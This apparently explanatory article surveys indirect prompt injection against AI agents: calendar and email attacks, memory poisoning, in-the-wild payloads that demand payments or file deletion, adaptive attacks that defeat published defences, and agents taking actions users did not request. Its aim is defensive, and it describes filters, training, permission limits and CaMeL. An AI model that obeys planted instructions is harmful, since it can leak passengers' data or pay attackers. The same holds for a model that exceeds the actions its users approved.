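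The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would make these attacks unlikely, because an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. They didn't test this estimate. A later case suggests it was optimistic, though Google's defences weren't exactly the set they had in mind. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the security company Miggo used a carefully worded invitation description to get private meeting data out of Gemini. That flaw has since been fixed too. Writing for Google's AI security team, Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this isn't a problem you "solve" and move on from, and that some injections may work without any input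 from the user.

### Injections that outlast the conversation

The planted invitation stays in the calendar, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that it takes effect only when the user asks about events, and even then not reliably. If the user deletes the invitation, later sessions are safe. An injection that gets the bot to save a note is harder to remove, because the note remains after the email or web page is gone.

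In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack can survive a reset if the assistant has saved it to memory. An injection led their test assistant to store part of the attack in its memory. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. That brought the instructions back into its context, and it started talking like a pirate. The effect was harmless, but a real attacker could have stored harmful instructions.

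Forcepoint, a security company, describes an attack that could be adapted to the airline. An agent reads a travel advisory about heavy rain. The page also contains an instruction to remember a certain company as the official emergency booking provider, which the agent saves to its memory. A month later, the user says her flight has been cancelled, and the agent recommends that company, which is a front for the attacker. By then the page may no longer exist. The saved note looks much like the preferences the memory is meant to hold, so someone skimming the stored notes could easily miss it.

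Researchers have carried out such attacks on commercial products. By 2024, Rehberger had planted instructions in ChatGPT's saved memory. According to Nassi and colleagues, the instructions opened a channel through which an attacker could remotely control ChatGPT and extract the data it processed.

In January 2026, OffSeq's *'ZombieAgent' Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reported a similar attack by researchers at the security company Radware, who got past ChatGPT's protections, took user data and left instructions in its long-term memory. Six months later, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) listed poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams had published in roughly ten days. The basic method has changed little since Greshake and colleagues' pirate demonstration. But assistants can now read inboxes and calendars and act on what they find there, so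 planted instructions can do more damage.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, but ordinary companies have also begun to plant memories in AI assistants, apparently as marketing. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found more than 50 distinct examples of what they call AI Recommendation Poisoning, from 31 companies in 14 industries. This is the best evidence so far that people outside research use memory attacks, but it doesn't show how many assistants changed their advice as a result.

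Whether an operator can trace these attacks depends on what it records. AlgeriaTech also claims that tracing them is nearly impossible because of the delay between planting an instruction and the harm it causes. But if the airline stores each note with its date, its conversation and a list of the documents the bot had read by then, staff can trace a bad note back to the email that caused it. Without these records, they may delete the note but leave the email in the customer's file, where the bot can read it and save the note again.

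### What people have found on the open web

Google's threat intelligence teams looked for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes in 2–3 billion web pages a month. They first searched for known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the initial matches were harmless, since articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Gemini then classified the results by intent, and people checked what remained.

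Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Other site owners wanted AI summaries to add context or promote their business over its rivals. Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google thought the deletion command it examined was unlikely to work.

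The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Its archive also leaves out most social media.

Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists several of them. One page contained instructions for assistants to credit its content to a named consultant and encourage users to hire him. Others contained a file-deletion command for coding agents or a request for the agent's secret key. The most specific included a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and every step needed to pay it. Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint infers from this detail that its author meant it for immediate use and not as a test. He may be right, but the detail doesn't show that any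 agent paid.

Another injection that Forcepoint found falsely claimed that the copyright owner had "expressly forbidden" the AI to answer questions about the page. If the airline's bot read such a claim on a hotel's website, it might refuse to tell a stranded passenger what the hotel offers. Google found many pages with text telling AI systems not to crawl them, and one with text meant to lure them to a second page that never finishes loading. Site owners may have understandable reasons for this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) concludes from its own survey that such interference is a growing source of tension between websites and the automated systems that read them. The airline will care less about the motive than about someone else deciding which questions its bot answers.

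Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither of the two investigations found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which suggests to its researchers that some of the people writing the injections share organised tools. These people usually hide the text from human readers by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it almost transparent or putting it in page comments and metadata.

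Clearer signs of fraud came in July 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler. In one, a site posed as the documentation for a software library and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents that the fake site was the authoritative one. In both campaigns, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them.

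Zscaler then sent its own test agent to these sites, running it on 26 models. Four made the fraudulent payment. Two others judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate, but none did when the real site was available for comparison. The planted text can therefore work on some models, but the payments took place in Zscaler's sandbox and don't show that the criminals collected any money. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

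The airline can't judge its risk from these surveys, because they cover public web pages and its bot mostly reads private email. Searching its mailbox for the same telltale phrases would find clumsy attempts, but it would have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to a colleague and didn't mention AI.

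## Training and filtering against injected instructions

The airline can't stop strangers from emailing its support address, so it needs a model that can read a hostile email without obeying it. Developers try to train models to do this. Operators can help by marking untrusted text or by adding a detector, a separate program that looks for injections in the model's input or for their effects in its output. These defences stop many known attacks, but they do much worse against an attacker who keeps adjusting his text until it gets through.

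### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft's version of marking is called spotlighting. The airline's hosting code would put a marker before and after each email, and the system prompt would explain that anything between the markers is material to read and never an instruction to follow. The code should pick new random markers for every request. Otherwise, an attacker who learned them could write the closing marker into his email and put his instructions after it. A similar method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the customer's request after the email so that the attacker's text doesn't come last.

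Both methods work with a rented model and cost little, because they add only a little text to each request. They can still make a bot worse at its job. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and travel tasks. Spotlighting made almost no difference to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 75% of the tasks with it and 74% without, but it lowered the completion rate of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 57% to 39%.

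PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, with hardened system prompts and Prompt Shields, its detection service. David C accepts that marking can make injection harder. But the markers are just more text in the same sequence, and nothing forces the model to respect them.

### Training the model to ignore injections

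OpenAI's models learn to rank system, developer, user and tool messages through training on an "instruction hierarchy", which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. The model's developer builds conversations in which a lower-ranked message conflicts with a higher-ranked one, then trains the model to give the response that the higher-ranked author would want. A customer using an airline's chatbot may still ask for shorter answers, because that doesn't conflict with the airline's instructions. The model should use tool results as information but not follow any instructions in them.

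Only someone who can train the model can add this defence, so the airline gets whatever its provider has built. The training can also go too far and make the model ignore instructions that the user wants it to follow. For example, a model that ignores all instructions in emails can't help a customer who asks it to follow the steps in a hotel's email.

Ye and colleagues point out that a trained model might resist an injection either by recognising that the text came from a tool or by recognising a familiar attack. Only the first would still protect the model if the attacker rephrased the command, and a test made of familiar attacks can't show which one the model relies on. Their role probes cast doubt on whether models recognise text by its source. After the researchers removed every role marker from a conversation, the passages of reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning.

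SecAlign uses preference training, which shows the model a good and a bad response to the same input. Suppose a customer asks for a summary of an email that also contains an instruction to look up other passengers' bookings. The good response summarises the email, and the bad one starts the lookups. Training compares the new model with the old one and increases this quantity:

log [P_new(good) / P_old(good)] − log [P_new(bad) / P_old(bad)]

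Here P is the probability that a model gives the response. The quantity grows when the good response becomes more likely than it was under the old model, or the bad one less likely. Measuring both against the old model discourages changes unrelated to the injection. An earlier method, StruQ, trained only on good responses and used reserved markers to separate instructions from data.

Meta SecAlign applies preference training to Llama 3.3 70B. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) on AgentDojo's standard attacks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, it completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 57% for ordinary Llama, so the training did not visibly reduce its ability to do those tasks.

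### Detectors and false alarms

Most of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. An operator can add one without changing the main model. It can check the input and block an email before the main model reads it, or check the output and stop an answer that repeats the system prompt.

Attacks are rare, so a detector that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a bot receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of honest messages. It would catch 99 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 102 would be real. If employees spent a minute checking each alarm, the checks would take 168 hours of work a day. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

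Having 9,999 false alarms is a nuisance if each one only adds an entry to a log, but thousands of honest customers get no help if the alarms block their messages.

Missing only one attack is also less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

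WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026) reports that the PIGuard detector ranked first in a large comparison by Mozilla AI. On AgentDojo, however, PIGuard cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, which is a very large loss for an office assistant.

### A layered design for chatbots that retrieve documents

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) combine marking with detectors in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents for the model to use in its answer. The researchers tested the design on a customer-support bot with a library of 500 documents, a fair comparison for the airline's bot.

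The first layer checks the customer's message against a list of known attack phrases and then runs a small classifier on it. The second layer tags each passage with its origin, gives the model rules about which origins it may take instructions from, and scans retrieved passages for attack phrases. The third layer checks the answer for text resembling the system prompt, harmful content and departures from the bot's usual manner. Together, the three layers add a median of 61 milliseconds per message.

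The second layer ranks retrieved documents above the customer, whereas OpenAI's scheme ranks tool results last. Ahmed and colleagues' order may suit a document library that only trusted staff can edit. It would be a mistake for the airline's emails, because an email from a stranger trying to harm a customer would outrank that customer.

With no defence, an average of 71.4% of attacks succeeded across GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All three layers together reduced that to 11.3%, but blocked or altered 4.8% of legitimate questions. With the best single layer, the check on answers, 38.6% of attacks still succeeded. With NeMo Guardrails, a published system that Ahmed and colleagues used for comparison, 35.1% succeeded and the false-alarm rate was 8.4%.

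These figures come from a test of only 284 attacks and 224 honest questions. Most of the 5,080 samples were used to train the classifier. Many of the attacks were rewordings of one another. If versions of the same attack fell into both the training and test sets, the test was easier than one with new attacks would have been.

The false-alarm rate of 4.8% for all three layers together is hard to accept, because the first layer alone had a rate of 5.1% and the second and third together had 7.4%. Adding a layer can't unblock a question that another layer has blocked. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the second layer removes injections before they reach the third, but honest questions contain no injections to remove. Even at 4.8%, the filters would interfere with about 48,000 honest messages a day on a bot that receives a million.

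Of the 32 attacks that succeeded against the full design, 12 used phrasing that the first layer didn't recognise. Another eight hid a suggestion in a retrieved document without wording it as a command. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knew nothing about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could look for more phrasings of both kinds.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

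An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted for the particular defence in place. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate was near zero, usually in tests that used a fixed list of attacks or an automated method that took no account of the defence.

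The team's methods all repeatedly propose attack texts, score how close each came to the goal, keep the best and revise them. In the search method, a language model revises the texts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning method, the attacking model learns from the scores. A third method uses the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change, but the team found it unreliable and used it on only one defence. The team also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

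The table shows the results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
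| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. An attacking model that had information about how MELON worked soon produced an instruction that applied only if the agent wasn't summarising. This raised the attack success rate against MELON on Llama from 76% to 95%.

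Training did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 5% with the fixed attack to 96% with the search, but the search needed a median of 37 tries before its first success, compared with 14 against ordinary Llama. Adding the PIGuard detector to Meta SecAlign lowered the search's success rate to 64%, while each of the other three detectors left it between 82% and 95%.

The reinforcement-learning attack beat StruQ in every case. It also beat Data Sentinel, which asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text and raises an alarm if the model fails. The attacker found wording that changed the model's task but still let it repeat the word. The remaining two defences, RPO (an automatically optimised system prompt) and Circuit Breakers (a training method), target jailbreaks. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

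Many successful injected texts looked like ordinary office procedure, such as a notice that company policy requires staff to log a change before making it. Real emails contain similar notices, so a detector strict enough to block the injected ones would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

A 99% success rate in the table means that the search found at least one working text in 99% of scenarios, not that 99 of 100 emails would work. The search also had access to the target's responses, including each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker usually wouldn't see. Still, an attacker could get some of this feedback from the airline by opening an account, emailing the support address about his own booking and asking the bot about it.

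A fixed test can make a model look much safer than it is. The standard template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and human competitors attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. That comparison favours the competitors, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search had one run.

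### What developers report about newer models

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. These results depend heavily on the number of attempts and on whether the developer's extra safeguards were switched on.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

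The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on a separate test in which the model operated a web browser. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attacks succeeded, while none succeeded across 129 scenarios when safeguards were on. The safeguards scan incoming text for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions. They are not part of the model itself, so an operator that rents only the model should plan for the 3.7% rate. Even with safeguards, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%, assuming the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks.

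Earlier cards show what happens with more attempts:

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

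The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the Opus 4.5 figures, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6. The rates differ between the coding environment and the graphical interface, so a single published rate does not apply to every use of a model. The fall from 33.6% in ten attempts to 2.0% in 15 may not be entirely due to progress, since Gray Swan's two tests may have used different attacks.

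Gray Swan has since published its own comparison of models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia's model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it, but operators who do should not assume that the model resists attacks as well as the best rented ones.

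### Whether training can solve the problem

Optimists can point to the falling rates and to a change in how developers train their models. Nasr and colleagues themselves note that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while training against new attacks generated during training gave meaningful protection. OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an internal model it built to find injections.

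The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes training in which GPT-Red is rewarded when it makes one of several defending models fail. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they can't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. In a separate trial, GPT-Red attacked a working AI-run vending machine and got it to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a $100 item to sell for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

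According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training set. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. False reasoning of the kind Ye and colleagues studied worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but works on Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of capability and no rise in needless refusals. The main drawback was the computing power required, which was on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest training jobs after a model's initial training.

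David C doubts that progress of this kind can end the problem, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, the fix for SQL injection. A parameterised query keeps the user's text separate from the command, so the database can't run that text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking, training and detection are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

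David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using access they lack, as when a stranger's email gets the airline's bot to look up bookings. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the harm. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

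GPT-5.6 Sol improved on earlier OpenAI models much more on OpenAI's own test than on an outside one. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures for Sol than for its best model of four months earlier on its hardest direct-injection benchmark. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The tests differ, since Gray Swan's measures indirect injection, and Anthropic, a competitor, published the comparison. OpenAI also reports accuracy above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. Still, the gap is what one would expect if Sol had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks much better than other people's.

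The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence for the optimists, because it appeared on an outside company's benchmark. The range from 2.3% to 94.3% in Gray Swan's comparison is also better evidence. All these models lack a built-in boundary, so its absence can't explain why some resist so much better than others. Training and other choices by developers evidently matter a lot, and David C's argument is no reason to think the rates have stopped falling.

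Nobody can promise that training and filtering will stop every injected instruction, because a measured success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried. Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, also work against attacks that no one has thought of yet. There may be little dispute left about whether complete protection can be promised. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

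At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a criminal who sent the airline 1,000 emails as strong as those in the Opus 5 test would succeed about twice. The airline might accept that if the worst result were a strange answer to a customer, but not if each success could expose any passenger's travel plans. So it also needs limits on the bot's tools that hold even when the model has been fooled.

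## Limiting what an agent's tools can do after a hijack

If the airline's model follows instructions in an attacker's email, the damage depends on which tool calls the hosting code will carry out. The airline can limit those calls in ordinary software, and no wording in an email can change the limits. But limits tight enough to stop an attacker may also stop the bot from doing things customers want.

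### Why tools make defence hard

Tools bring in text that nobody has vetted. The airline may have checked its help articles, but it hasn't checked the strangers' emails that the email search returns or the text that hotels supply to the hotel-price service.

Tools also act with someone else's authority. The booking system receives the same request whether a customer's question or a stranger's email led to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized.

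Reviewing each tool separately doesn't reveal what several can do together. An attacker can use a booking lookup that only reads data and a chat window that displays images to copy travel plans to his own server, though neither tool seems dangerous alone. Five tools make 10 pairs to review and 20 make 190, not counting longer chains. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds to the problem because it encourages people to connect tools from different makers, none of whom knows which others are in use. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a case where a single product carried the same risk. GitHub's official MCP server could read private code, read public issues that anyone can file, and publish changes where an attacker could see them.

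The last reason, which is harder to engineer away, is that agents are useful because they choose actions based on what they read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data is, such as forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague. Doing whatever is due today in a to-do app is data-dependent, since the agent can't know which tools it needs until it reads the list. An injection exploits this dependence on the list's text, but a defence that stopped all of that text from influencing the agent's actions would also prevent it from doing the tasks.

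### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Willison warns about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops data theft, so they also serve as a test of whether an agent is vulnerable to it. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's way of sending data out.

The airline can do the same by having its chat window show only images from its own servers and links from a fixed list. An attacker could still send data out through an approved domain that forwards requests elsewhere, as happened in EchoLeak.

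Even with every exit closed, the bot could still pay a refund to the wrong person. Willison's conditions don't cover that, because no data leaves. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends them to harmful actions. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
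- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check. The airline's bot has all three because it reads emails (A), looks up bookings (B) and pays refunds (C). Meta gives a similar example of a public travel assistant that searches the web and holds customers' private details. Its design keeps A and B but restricts C. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs.

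The airline could instead give up A by letting the agent read email only from known senders, but then most customers couldn't send receipts. Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

The rule treats a bot that can refund $5 the same as one that can refund $50,000. Counting by session is also risky for a bot with memory, because a note saved from a hostile email brings the attacker's text into later sessions, even if the bot opens no email in them. The airline should count memory as untrusted input, unless code restricts notes to fixed choices such as "aisle" or "window". Meta warns that the rule doesn't deal with agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, false statements in an answer or users who approve a warning without reading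 it.

### Narrow permissions and spending caps

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. For the booking lookup, the hosting code should take the customer's identity from her login and ignore any identity the model supplies. The model then can't reach another passenger's booking, whatever instructions its input contains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same restriction for a furniture shop's support bot that files returns and cancels orders.

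The refund tool should also check its inputs against the airline's records. Amit argues that every tool behind an agent needs such checks, because the model should never make the final decision on whether a payment or booking is valid.

Another defence, called the tool filter, has the model choose the tools a request needs before it reads anything untrusted, and disables the rest. When Costa and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo test set, successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The filter can't help when an attacker wants a tool that the customer's request also needs. For example, if a customer asks for a refund, the refund tool stays on and an attacker could use it too.

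Spending caps limit the loss from attacks that get past other checks. If the airline adds a daily total of $5,000 to its limit of $200 per refund, an attacker who defeats every other check can take at most $5,000 a day. He could also use up the total deliberately to keep honest customers from getting refunds, so once the bot reaches the cap, it should pass claims to staff instead of refusing them. Caps work less well for privacy, since a single leaked itinerary can put a passenger in danger.

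### Asking a person to confirm

The hosting code can hold a tool call until a person approves it. Who should approve it depends on the attack. If a hijacked agent tries to send a customer's refund to a stranger, the customer can be the approver, because she has every reason to refuse. But a dishonest customer will approve a refund she isn't owed, so an employee has to decide doubtful claims.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes two forms of confirmation in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user approves or rejects the proposed action. In the other, the agent returns control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action is taken. An airline employee could use the second form to correct a refund from $200 to the $140 on the receipt.

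Requiring approval for an agent's actions protects only if people look at what they approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

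The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its members still made most decisions themselves. They let 148 unrequested actions through, 133 of which they had personally approved. At four rules each, the group had 35 people, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total, so about 60% went ahead. The group asked to approve each action blocked about 20 percentage points more, which implies that roughly 40% still got through. Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than standing rules did. The unrequested actions came from the agent itself, with no attacker involved. An attacker could choose an action that looked routine, so human approval may well block a smaller share of actions after a hijack than it did here.

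*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports from real use of problems with agents' handling of files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't convey what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks ordinary, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

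*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often, so they may be supervising differently rather than simply less. Interrupting offers little protection against an irreversible payment, which goes through before anyone can stop it.

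Coding tools are moving away from asking users to approve each action. Willison notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which a model reviews actions, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. That may be sensible if people approve nearly everything, but the model can make mistakes too.

The airline should ask for approval rarely and make each request informative. Ordinary code should write the request from the actual tool call, giving the amount and the destination account, because the model's own description may repeat the attacker's version. A careful reader can still miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email that carries stolen data in invisible characters.

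The software must also check that the approval is real. Constantin describes an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, in which another browser extension forged the click that starts certain built-in tasks. The assistant then read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Users who had switched on "Act without asking" saw no sign of the attack.

### Fixed plans and other patterns

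Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models. They propose six designs for more limited agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Possible use by the airline |
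|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Trigger a listed action | Open the refund-status page |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls | Find the booking, then the receipt, then pay |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get his own document misclassified | Check each email for a hotel receipt |
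| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns | Extract the amount from a receipt |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify values inside the program | Handle a refund with several steps |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Influence the step that comes before removal | Search fares, then present them without the original message |

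The action selector is the strictest design because no outside text ever comes back to the model. It also makes less use of what a language model is good at. If the airline's bot can choose from only 30 actions, it can't help a customer who needs something else.

A fixed plan is more flexible, but an injection can still misuse any tool in the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could not change the order of the commands, but it could change which files they act on and where the files go, and so move sensitive files to a public drive.

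For a customer-service bot, the same team suggests the action selector and context minimisation, mainly to defend against the customer's own messages. A customer might ask for a car quote and add an instruction to apply a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search and the software deletes the message, so the instruction is gone when the model writes the quote. The team assumed the shop's documents came from its own employees. The airline's bot also reads email from the public, so it needs one of the designs that separate reading from acting.

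### One refund through CaMeL

Willison proposed the dual-LLM design in 2023. The planning model, also called the privileged model, refers to untrusted text only by label. For example, it might request the account number in an email, and ordinary software would store the result under a label such as ACCOUNT. The planning model can then request a payment to ACCOUNT without reading the stored text.

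That keeps an injection from adding new actions, but the attacker can still change the account number. Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also tracks where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

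Suppose the airline pays refunds to a bank account when a customer's card has expired. A customer emails to ask for $140 for her hotel and forwards the receipt from a booking site. Someone has hidden a line in the receipt with instructions to pay a different account. She then writes in the chat, "Please pay the hotel refund I asked for in my email." The planning model receives her chat message and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes this plan:

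```
email = get_email(booking, topic="hotel receipt")
claim = reading_model("Find the amount and the account to pay", email)
pay_refund(booking, claim.amount, claim.account)
```

The interpreter fetches the email and gives it to the reading model. In the worst case, the hidden line fools the reading model completely, and the model returns $140 and the attacker's account number. The interpreter stores these values with the following labels.

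| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| booking | The customer's login | The customer and airline staff |
| email | Outside email | The customer and airline staff |
| claim.amount | Outside email, through the reading model | The customer and airline staff |
| claim.account | Outside email, through the reading model | The customer and airline staff |

Anything the reading model produces inherits the labels of what it read, so the attacker can't make his account number look trustworthy by wording the email differently. Before the interpreter calls the refund tool, it runs the airline's policy:

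```
def refund_policy(booking, amount, account):
    if amount.value > 200:
        return deny("over the refund limit")
    if not account.sources <= {"customer chat", "booking system"}:
        return deny("account number from an untrusted source")
    return allow()
```

The amount passes the policy check, but the account number fails because it came from an outside email, and the policy accepts only the chat or the booking system as its source. The interpreter blocks the call, so no money moves. If the hidden line had been a request for other passengers' bookings, it would have had no effect, because the reading model has no tools and the plan contains no such lookup.

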